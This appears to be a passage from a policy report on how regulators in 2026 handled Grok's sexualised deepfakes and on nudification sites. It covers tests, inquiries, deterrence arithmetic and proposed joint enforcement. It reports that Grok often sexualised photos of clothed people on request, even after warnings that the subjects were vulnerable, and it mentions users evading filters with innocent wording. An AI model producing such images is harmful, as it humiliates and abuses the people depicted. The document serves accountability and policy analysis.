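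AI Forensics then looked at about 2,000 Grok conversations from 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). Outsiders can see a private conversation only if a user shares the link, so the sample doesn't represent all Grok use, and the share among all users is probably lower. But it shows that the filters xAI said it had extended on 14 January let a lot of sexual content through.

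Reuters published a more careful test in February. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and the UK, submitted photos of fully clothed people and asked the Grok chatbot to sexualise them. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it often complied, even when the reporters had warned that the people depicted were vulnerable or would be humiliated. The public @Grok account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same numbers. When Reuters sent the companies detailed questions, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

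In June, *WIRED* reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's platform, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of the pictures may have been months old, so the report is stronger evidence that xAI was slow to delete them than that Grok was still making them.

In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), an article on Ofcom's inquiry, cited Reuters for the claim that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people who had not consented. This was misleading because the claim appears to come from Reuters' February test. Ofcom itself reported no such finding in October. The Reuters test is the latest of these tests to show what Grok would make on request, and xAI has changed its filters since.

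For the standalone service, the January restrictions count as a promise (level 2), because xAI announced a change but outsiders found that the product behaved as before.

### Why Canada did not accept that violations had halved

In March 2026 X Corp. told the Canadian office that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The office was not satisfied, because people could still generate and share such pictures on X, and X Corp. had not given the original number of violations, so nobody could tell how many remained. xAI had supplied no figures for the standalone service and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made there. The office also thought the companies had taken too long to add technical barriers.

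The missing starting number is the most serious of these. If violations had been as common as the Center's estimate of sexualised images, Grok would have been making about 270,000 a day, and halving that would still leave more than 130,000. But X Corp. may have been counting something much narrower, such as posts its staff had removed, in which case the remaining number could be small. The office had no way to tell which of these was the case.

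X had also revised its policies and guidelines on 16 and 22 January, so the meaning of "violation" may have changed. If the rules became stricter, the later count would be higher than under the old rules, and the real improvement would be larger than half. AI Forensics' samples also suggest a larger improvement, since the share of @Grok's pictures with minimal clothing fell by about four-fifths. X Corp. could perhaps have made a stronger case by publishing the counts and definitions behind its claim.

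X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts with intimate or child abuse imagery after reports from users in Canada. No one knows how many of Grok's pictures showed Canadians, but 126 is far below all the worldwide estimates. Complaints reveal little about the scale of the problem because many victims never learn that a picture exists, and others may not want to look for it in order to report it.

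### What Canada asked for

The office sent the companies its preliminary findings and five recommendations. It published them with the replies on 11 June.

| Recommendation | Due | The companies' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until they can show that the safeguards prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused as unwarranted |
| Set up a formal process for spotting privacy problems in new products | Within six months | Accepted, though they said they already had one and would report on improving it |
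| Commission an independent audit of the safeguards on all three versions of Grok, with statistics | Every year until the problem is resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Within six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and on better reporting and assessment | Within three months | Accepted |

The companies also offered quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards and removal systems work. They agreed to every step that would produce documents but refused the one that would have taken a product away from its users, a pattern familiar from the joint investigations.

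xAI described further changes in its reply. It had improved the detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and the recognition of minors. It had barred non-paying users of the standalone service from generating anything in its "Imagine" tab and limited what they could generate in the chat. It was also testing a system that would consider the context of a request, which would address the trick of using innocent words to get round a filter. The office found this encouraging but noted that the companies had described what the safeguards would do and had not shown what they did. It recorded the complaint as well-founded and not resolved.

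The joint statement came before these changes, so it could have contributed to them. Canada's privacy office is the likelier cause because it had written to the companies by name, asked for evidence and recommended suspending the product. Inquiries in London, Dublin and Brussels were also open, and any of them could have had some influence. Anyone can check the bar on non-paying users by opening an account, so it reaches level 3. The new filters are at level 2 until somebody tests them.

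The public doesn't know whether X Corp. and xAI have kept their promises to Canada, because the companies report to the office, which undertook to monitor the commitments but not to publish the companies' figures. Counting from 11 June, the progress report on warnings was due around 11 September. The two six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026, so the companies may still meet those. No date has been set for the initial audit. That is the most important promise, because an auditor with access to the systems could measure directly what reporters can only estimate from samples.

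### Ofcom's narrower case

Ofcom first opened a broad investigation of X's Irish company under the Online Safety Act, covering illegal content, such as intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and the protection of children from legal pornography. On 3 February it said that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

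On 17 February Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, which it would run in February and March using its own accounts and devices. Most of the other regulators had no outside test of this kind, but the audit did not cover the standalone Grok service, where reporters had found the worst results. Ofcom has apparently not published what the audit found about Grok's images.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, reported that some accounts could still reach pornography without passing the age check X was supposed to require. When Ofcom raised this, X changed its systems immediately. Ofcom then stopped pursuing the duties on children's access, without deciding whether X had broken them, and continued investigating illegal content.

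The narrowed investigation still covers the pictures that started it, because intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material are both illegal content. Ofcom also noted that the age-check problem had little to do with the reports about Grok. But Ofcom took nine months to reach this stage and has not yet issued a provisional notice, in which it would formally accuse X of a breach and invite a reply. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

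The age-check episode is the best evidence in the Grok cases that a regulator caused a change. Ofcom used its formal powers to find a specific fault and told X, which fixed it at once. The change reaches level 3, and Ofcom is still monitoring it. Ofcom has had a similar result on another subject. In May it accepted X's commitments to review reports of hate and terrorist content faster, and in October X's own quarterly figures showed that X had met the targets. Both cases involved a single regulator that could impose a large fine.

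### The privacy inquiries and the Commission

Unlike Ofcom, the UK privacy regulator can examine xAI, but it has apparently announced no decision since it opened its investigation on 3 February.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission told X on 16 February that it was opening an inquiry into the images and announced it the next day. It has not published an outcome for this inquiry either. The inquiry is separate from one that the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened in April 2025 into whether X could lawfully use Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

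In November 2026 the Irish regulator had a quicker success with a different product. It called X's use of data about other people, gathered through the Grok Bot agent, a serious concern and asked X to stop training AI models on it. According to EconoTimes, X confirmed to *Politico* that it had paused. The regulator probably caused the pause, since it followed the request, but outsiders cannot see what X trains on, so the pause counts as level 2. It does not affect whether Grok will undress a person in a photo.

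An earlier example of the same approach came in August 2024, when X agreed to suspend training Grok on Europeans' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). X agreed after the regulator made an urgent application to the Irish High Court. That experience probably made X more likely to agree to a request without court action two years later.

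On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several global companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages accessed through AI agents. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) does not name the companies. X may be one of them, since the regulator oversees X for the EU and the subject is close to the Grok Bot dispute. But the regulator described companies that had planned to use such data, whereas *Politico* reported that X had already used it.

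The European Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026, the Commission announced that it would examine whether X had done this before adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The same day, it widened a December 2023 case about how X recommends posts. An official told reporters that the Commission was not convinced by X's fixes, although X had announced the main ones twelve days earlier.

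The case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her analysis. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In one, X had called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and its controls adequate. xAI had underestimated the same danger in its own impact assessment. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X's reports should have covered it, though X could say that Grok is a separate service. Her conclusion seems right for @Grok at least, since it posts its pictures directly into X's threads.

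Vergnolle also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. She sees the case as a test of whether Europe will enforce its rules while the American government presses it to relax them. The ban on nudification tools that began to apply in December does not by itself remove this obstacle to enforcement, because the Commission has had the legal tools to act since the beginning.

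### What the regulators did together

The joint statement is the only action on AI-generated images in 2026 that many privacy regulators demonstrably took together. The Canadian, British and Irish regulators all signed it while investigating Grok themselves.

The Irish inquiry is also cooperative, but only because the GDPR requires Ireland to consult the other EU authorities concerned. Ireland does not appear to have sent them a draft decision yet.

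The other cases ran in parallel. Canada's regulator worked alone and described its evidence as the companies' written answers and public sources. It listed no material from a foreign regulator, though its list was not exhaustive. Canada and the UK had the practical means to run a joint case. They had an agreement for sharing evidence, had finished a joint investigation of 23andMe the year before, and opened their Grok cases less than three weeks apart.

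Speed may explain why the Canadian and UK regulators did not run a joint investigation. The Canadian office wrote that it covered X Corp. and xAI in a single report because the matter was pressing. It published its findings less than five months after opening the case, while the quickest of the joint investigations took a year. Unlike the Canadian office, the UK regulator also has to prepare for a possible fine and an appeal, so a joint investigation might still be unfinished.

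Some of the dates suggest private contact between regulators. On 3 February Ofcom explained that it could not investigate xAI, and on the same day the UK privacy regulator opened a case that included xAI. On 17 February Ofcom announced its audit and Ireland announced its inquiry. The 3 February actions look like a deliberate division of work between the two UK regulators, but the timing on 17 February could be a coincidence. Digital Watch calls the investigations parallel, and none of the regulators has described a shared plan.

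Working separately weakened the regulators' evidence. Ofcom tested X with its own accounts, while Canada relied on the companies' descriptions and on estimates from outside groups. X Corp. gave Canada its claim that violations had halved in March, the month Ofcom's audit was due to finish. If the audit included requests for sexualised images, its results could have helped Canada judge that claim, but there is no sign that Canada saw them.

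## What it would take to enforce rules on image generators

X Corp. and xAI could refuse to suspend Grok's image tool because Canada's regulator could not threaten them with a penalty. Penalties work only if the company believes that ignoring an order will cost more than obeying it.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The threat of a penalty should work when *p* × *F* × *c* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator penalises the company, *F* is the size of the penalty, *c* is the share the regulator collects, and *G* is what the company gains by not complying. That gain includes the money it saves on safeguards and the income from users who would leave if the safeguards existed.

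Suppose a company gains €6 million a year worldwide from weak filters on its image generator. One country's regulator can fine it €20 million and collect all of it, but has so many cases that the chance of a fine is only 10% a year. The expected penalty is €2 million a year, so the company makes more money by keeping the weak filters. Strengthening them would become the more profitable choice only if the chance of a fine exceeded 30% a year.

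A network can raise *p*, because shared tests make violations easier to find and one team's legal work can help the others. If the chance rises to 35%, the expected penalty is €7 million and the company should improve its filters. But if the company keeps most of its money abroad and the regulator can collect only a fifth of any fine, the expected penalty falls to €1.4 million. Even a certain fine would then cost the company only €4 million, so better detection alone would not give it enough reason to improve its filters.

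A network can raise *c* only if one of its members has power over the company's assets. It cannot raise *F*, which legislators set, but penalties from different countries add up. Five regulators that each have a 10% chance of collecting €20 million cost the company an expected €10 million, even if the other four are as slow as the first.

A company can also comply in one country at a time. If it gains only €500,000 in the first country and can improve its filters there alone, a €2 million threat is enough to make it do so. This protects people poorly against likeness harms, because the user and the person in the photo may live in different countries. A filter for users in Canada doesn't protect a Canadian whose picture someone edits in Texas.

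A fine collected after four years of appeals deters a company less than one due next month. An order to block a service avoids the problem of collecting a fine, because the company loses its local revenue at once.

### Four kinds of target

| Target | Chance of a penalty | Share a regulator can collect | Most promising pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform with local revenue | Fair, because its owner is known and many regulators watch it | Nearly all, once appeals end | Fines and orders in several countries |
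| Foreign firm without local revenue | Often high | Almost none | Courts and authorities where it keeps its assets |
| Anonymous nudification site | Low, because regulators cannot identify the owner | Almost none | The companies that supply the site |
| Freely downloadable model | Low after its release | Depends on where the developer is | Rules before release, and pressure on sites that host models |

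Regulators are most likely to succeed against large platforms, which is also where a network helps most. If a foreign firm has no local revenue, 61 authorities could each fine it and still collect nothing, as Clearview AI's unpaid fines suggest.

### What happened to nudification services

Italy's privacy regulator has tried to stop a nudification service, Clothoff, directly. It opened an investigation in August 2025 (datenschutz notizen, *The Italian Data Protection Authority Orders an Immediate Stop to Deepfake App*). On 1 October it declared the site's use of personal data unlawful and immediately restricted the processing of Italian users' data (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). The operator was a company in the British Virgin Islands, so the regulator had little hope of collecting a fine.

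On 18 December the regulator issued a general warning about generating content from other people's voices or images, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guarantor for the Protection of Personal Data investigation into artificial intelligence services*. In its deepfake measures that month, it said companies need both an ordinary lawful basis and one of the GDPR's special justifications for sensitive data, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. This is stricter than the position implied by the provisions Ireland listed when it opened its Grok inquiry.

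Despite these steps, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still open in Italy and Germany on 2 December 2026, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation for the news outlet Indicator. The public article identifies the sites only by codes, so it does not show whether Clothoff is among them. The simplest way to find out whether Clothoff's operator obeyed would be to try the site from an Italian connection and record the date.

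Australia has had more visible results. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a UK-based company on 8 September 2025, according to its notice (2025). The company's services drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month, offered options such as "schoolgirl", and had featured in cases of students making sexual images of classmates. By 27 November the company had blocked Australian users from three services, according to Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025).

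The three services later returned under a new owner, with age checks. In the meantime, eSafety had approached another provider, based in Argentina, which did not reply. In May, eSafety (2026) gave it a formal order with a 14-day deadline, backed by penalties of up to A$49.5 million and the power to have search engines remove the site from their results. In June, another three services withdrew from Australia, including one that had received an order in May, almost certainly the Argentine provider's, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* dates the announcement to 26 June.

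A seventh service, which received an order in early June, promised to comply within three weeks. The six that withdrew or added age checks reach level 3 on the scale of change, and the seventh reaches level 2. The Argentine case is the most informative because the same regulator contacted the same company twice. The company ignored a request but responded to an order. Houseparty similarly answered the UK regulator after ignoring six authorities.

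The Australian result has two weaknesses. The codes behind the 2026 orders aim to keep children off the services, so an adult who passes an age check may still be able to turn a colleague's photo into a nude. The services also probably lost little by leaving Australia, since 100,000 Australian visits is a small number next to the more than 38 million that the ten sites in Indicator's test drew worldwide in October 2026.

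In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney seized the domain names of twelve sites that hosted AI-generated sexual videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). The US Justice Department has made similar seizures (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). A seizure disables the address, but the operator may still have the files and can register another name. The District Attorney did not say whether anyone would face charges.

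### Companies that keep the sites running

Even an operator nobody can identify needs hosting, a way to attract visitors and a way to take payments. The companies that provide these services usually have known addresses and local revenue. Each earns very little from any one nudification site, so *G* is tiny and even a modest threat should be enough.

Morgan, Farid and Nightingale, researchers in the UK and the United States, checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 38 sites dedicated to AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent. Cloudflare appeared most often as the host, Google as the supplier of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail as the email provider, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Cloudflare often relays traffic for sites stored elsewhere, so some of these sites may have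 had a different host, but a regulator could still ask Cloudflare who that host is.

App stores seem to have removed the most obvious products. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's store aimed specifically at making nude images, but a Google search immediately brought up pages that listed and promoted nudification websites. The European Commission, however, said in December 2026 that app stores were often the main route to these tools. Both could be right if people use general photo-editing apps that don't advertise nudification, or if dedicated apps have since returned.

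Advertising is harder to control. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Meta blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and has sued a company that advertised such tools on its platform. Mantzarlis still found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

Payment companies may have the most influence over sites that charge their users. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after *The New York Times* reported that it hosted videos of child abuse and rape. Within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified users. Pornhub was a known business that depended on advertisers and subscribers, whereas a small nudification site may switch to cryptocurrency. Even then, cutting off card payments would be useful because the site would lose some customers.

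Regulators should be careful with this kind of pressure. A host or payment company that wants to avoid trouble may drop a customer without hearing its side, so a lawful adult site or news archive could lose its services over a false complaint. Operators can also move to suppliers in countries that don't cooperate. A formal order that names a site, gives reasons and allows an appeal takes longer than an informal request but is fairer.

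### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run a copy. According to Mantzarlis, at least two of the ten sites sent users' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label doesn't prove which model the sites used, and Alibaba may have had no contact with them.

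A developer cannot switch off a copy of its model on someone else's computer, and whoever runs that copy can often remove the filters or retrain it. Any deterrent therefore has to work before release, when the developer can still test the model, leave nude pictures out of its training data or decide not to publish it. After release, regulators can still pursue the services built on the model.

Regulators can also enforce rules through the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face, the best known, changed its terms after eSafety warned it that Australians were using models from the site to make sexual images of children, including real children. According to eSafety, account holders must now take steps to reduce the risks of the models they upload, and Hugging Face must enforce that rule when it learns of a breach. If it does not, eSafety can seek a penalty.

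This is a visible change in the rules (level 3), but a narrow one. The new terms specifically target child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, so they may not help an adult victim. People can also pass copies of a model to one another after Hugging Face has deleted it.

### Laws with binding force

| Law or procedure | Main power | Who enforces it | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, through the European Data Protection Board | Orders and fines on companies, and binding decisions on regulators | National data protection authorities | A ban on some of Meta's advertising in 2023 |
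| EU Digital Services Act | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | European Commission for the largest services, national authorities for the rest | A €120 million fine on X, and an open case on Grok |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | Took effect on 2 December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Prison for people who publish the images, and a 48-hour removal duty for platforms | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | A first prison sentence, and warnings to a dozen websites |

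Under the GDPR's urgent procedure, a national authority can impose measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board for a binding decision, which is due within two weeks, sooner than under the Board's ordinary procedure.

Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used this procedure against Meta in 2023. Its regulator temporarily banned advertising on Facebook and Instagram that relied on tracking people's behaviour without their consent, and fined Meta one million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the Board instructed Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area within two weeks. Days later, Meta announced that Europeans could either consent to the advertising or pay for a version without it.

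An authority worried about an image generator could do the same if it could show that the danger was urgent. The Board's other procedure, for disputes, is not available in the Grok inquiry until Ireland circulates a draft decision.

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whereas the ten nudification sites together had 6.3 million EU visits in October 2026. The Commission can still reach those sites through the companies that send them visitors. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed and reduced the spread of nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. An information request is an early step and does not mean the companies broke the law.

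The ban passed quickly. The Commission proposed the package containing it in November 2025, and the EU's Official Journal published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026). Parliament had approved it in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The ban applies to foreign developers who serve people in the EU and lets national authorities remove a system from the market (Euronews, 2026).

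The AI Act ban, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A system falls under the ban if its intended purpose is to make such material. A general image generator also falls under it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and correct misuse.

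This wording answers some of the questions that the Canadian findings on Grok left open. A system's ability to produce an abusive picture does not by itself break the law if its safeguards are adequate. A regulator can repeat a test to show that a result is reproducible. The law still sets no acceptable failure rate, and the phrase "intimate parts" may not cover pictures of women in bikinis, which would leave out many of the pictures in the Grok scandal. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

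If users have to retrain a downloadable model before it will undress people in images, its developer can argue that the retraining is a significant modification. That argument is much weaker if the model will undress people without retraining.

The fines are a weaker threat to small operators than the headline figure suggests. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, so a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €140,000. If it makes €500,000 a year from the banned service, it would still profit after paying that fine. Removing the service from the market is a more serious threat, but that again depends on hosts, search engines and payment companies.

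The sites had done little to prepare, and their main safeguard was making users tick a box or click through a warning to confirm consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist, and none rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is good evidence that the sites had no working check, but it does not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture was not real.

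Of ten sites checked on the first day of the EU's ban on AI "nudification", only one, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). A first-day count is weak evidence of how well authorities will enforce the ban. Checking the same ten sites and their successors in the spring of 2027 would be a much fairer test. The Commission says victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so they don't have to wait for a regulator to act.

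The US act does not ban the tools, and applies only once somebody publishes or threatens to publish an image. A victim whose image is still online after the 48-hour removal deadline can report the platform to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The Commission warned a dozen websites in May 2026, when the removal duty took effect.

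Prosecutors have gone further with individuals. James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the act, received 15 years in prison in September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His crimes also involved real images and threats of violence, so the sentence doesn't show what someone would receive for deepfakes alone. An Australian court has also punished publication, ordering a penalty of A$343,500 (eSafety, *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*). Such cases may deter other users, but they don't penalize the service that made the images.

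### What stands in the way

The American pressure on European regulators that Vergnolle describes makes a penalty less likely for the companies that could pay one. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

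Privacy regulators are somewhat better protected than the Commission, because the GDPR requires governments to respect their independence. But governments set the regulators' budgets, and a small country that fears American tariffs may not want its regulator to lead a case against an American company. Acting as a group makes it harder to single out one country for retaliation. Nobody has tested whether that protection would hold in a case about AI-generated images.

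Small budgets can limit enforcement even in countries that host large companies. Ireland's AI Office, which must enforce the nudification ban where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, was five months old when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU. Pursuing an anonymous site is a poor use of a small office's time, since tracing the owner may take months and the site can reopen under another name in a day.

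Other agencies also regulate these images, often with better tools than privacy regulators have. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Most pictures that people make privately with a chatbot are outside Ofcom's remit, but the UK privacy regulator can investigate them, so the two have good reason to work on the same company. In the EU, the new ban adds a third kind of authority to many cases, and each kind has its own rules about sharing evidence.

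Having some members that cannot issue fines is the smallest of these problems. Canada's regulator can still test products, publish findings and go to the Federal Court, and its evidence may help an authority that can fine. But when most of a group's members lack that power, the company has little to fear from any of them.

### A stronger design

A smaller group within the Global Privacy Assembly could do more than sign a statement. Ten or so authorities would be enough, as long as several could fine a company or ban its data processing. The group would agree on a lead regulator, a shared test, a common deadline, a plan for national orders and a public report on the results. Members would need written arrangements for sharing evidence, but not a treaty.

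**A named lead regulator** would deal with the company, keep the timetable and collect the results. The GDPR already works this way. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which often leads, also discusses AI products with companies before launch through a voluntary scheme. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) compares the scheme to a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under supervision. An image tool is much easier to change before launch.

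Other regulators may end up waiting for a lead regulator that is slow or unwilling to upset a local employer. In the EU, the European Data Protection Board can overrule the lead, but no one can in an informal network. The group should therefore choose a lead based on its powers and how many of its residents are affected, whether or not the company is based there. It should also agree that another member takes over if the lead misses a deadline. For Grok, the UK regulator would be a sensible choice because it can impose fines and is already investigating both xAI and X.

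Sweeps show that more than twenty authorities can use the same questionnaire in the same week. A shared test of whether a generator refuses abusive requests would take longer but is feasible. If ten authorities each ran 300 trials on a service at two minutes a trial, each would spend ten hours and together they would have 3,000 results.

The legal difficulty is more serious than the workload. A test with an invented face may not prove a breach, and a test with a real photo may be illegal in some countries. Mantzarlis suggests either a legal safe harbour for tests on real images that people have donated for testing, or full access to how the services process photos. Until legislators create the safe harbour, only members whose law already allows tests on real photos could run them, and the other members would have to rely on those results.

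Regulators would need to set a common deadline. Australia's 14-day orders are a good model because they set out what the company had to do and what could follow if it did not. A shared deadline also means a company loses fewer users by complying, since some will leave a service that blocks sexual images if a rival still makes them.

Procedures differ between countries, and a company has a right to answer the evidence before a regulator decides against it. A regulator that promised an order in two weeks could lose in court for ignoring that right. Regulators should therefore set a common date for the company's reply and a repeat test, but each should set its own date for a decision.

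**National orders prepared in advance.** After their joint findings on Clearview, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec issued similar orders in the same month. A larger group could agree in advance on the wording of an order and on the failures that would justify one. In the invented example, no single country could have forced the company to build a better filter, but modest threats from five countries were enough together.

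Committing to an order in advance is the hardest part of the design to defend. A regulator that does so before hearing the company has prejudged the case, and judges could overturn the order for that reason alone. Members could safely promise only that, if the test finds failures above an agreed level, they will open a case and decide it by a set date. Some would then decide differently, as the Canadian offices did over OpenAI, and the company would try to use the mildest decision against the others. That is still better for the people depicted than most members making no decision.

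Regulators would have to direct orders against anonymous sites to hosts, search engines and payment companies instead of the sites' operators. Members of their network could send these companies the same evidence on the same day, each using whatever powers it has. Many privacy regulators have no clear power to give such orders, so the network would also need to include online safety regulators.

**A public follow-up report.** The follow-up report on the video-calling letter did not list what each company had done. A better report would name each large service and give its results from the first and repeat tests. That would provide the outside check that level 4 requires, and smaller authorities could use the results to open their own cases.

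Publishing the results could also help abusers by showing them which service fails most often. eSafety withholds the names of nudification sites for this reason. The group could give a large company a few weeks to repair its filters before publication, and leave dedicated nudification sites unnamed. A company that made no repairs would have to withdraw the feature or have its failures made public. Regulators would have to accept some risk that people would misuse the published report.
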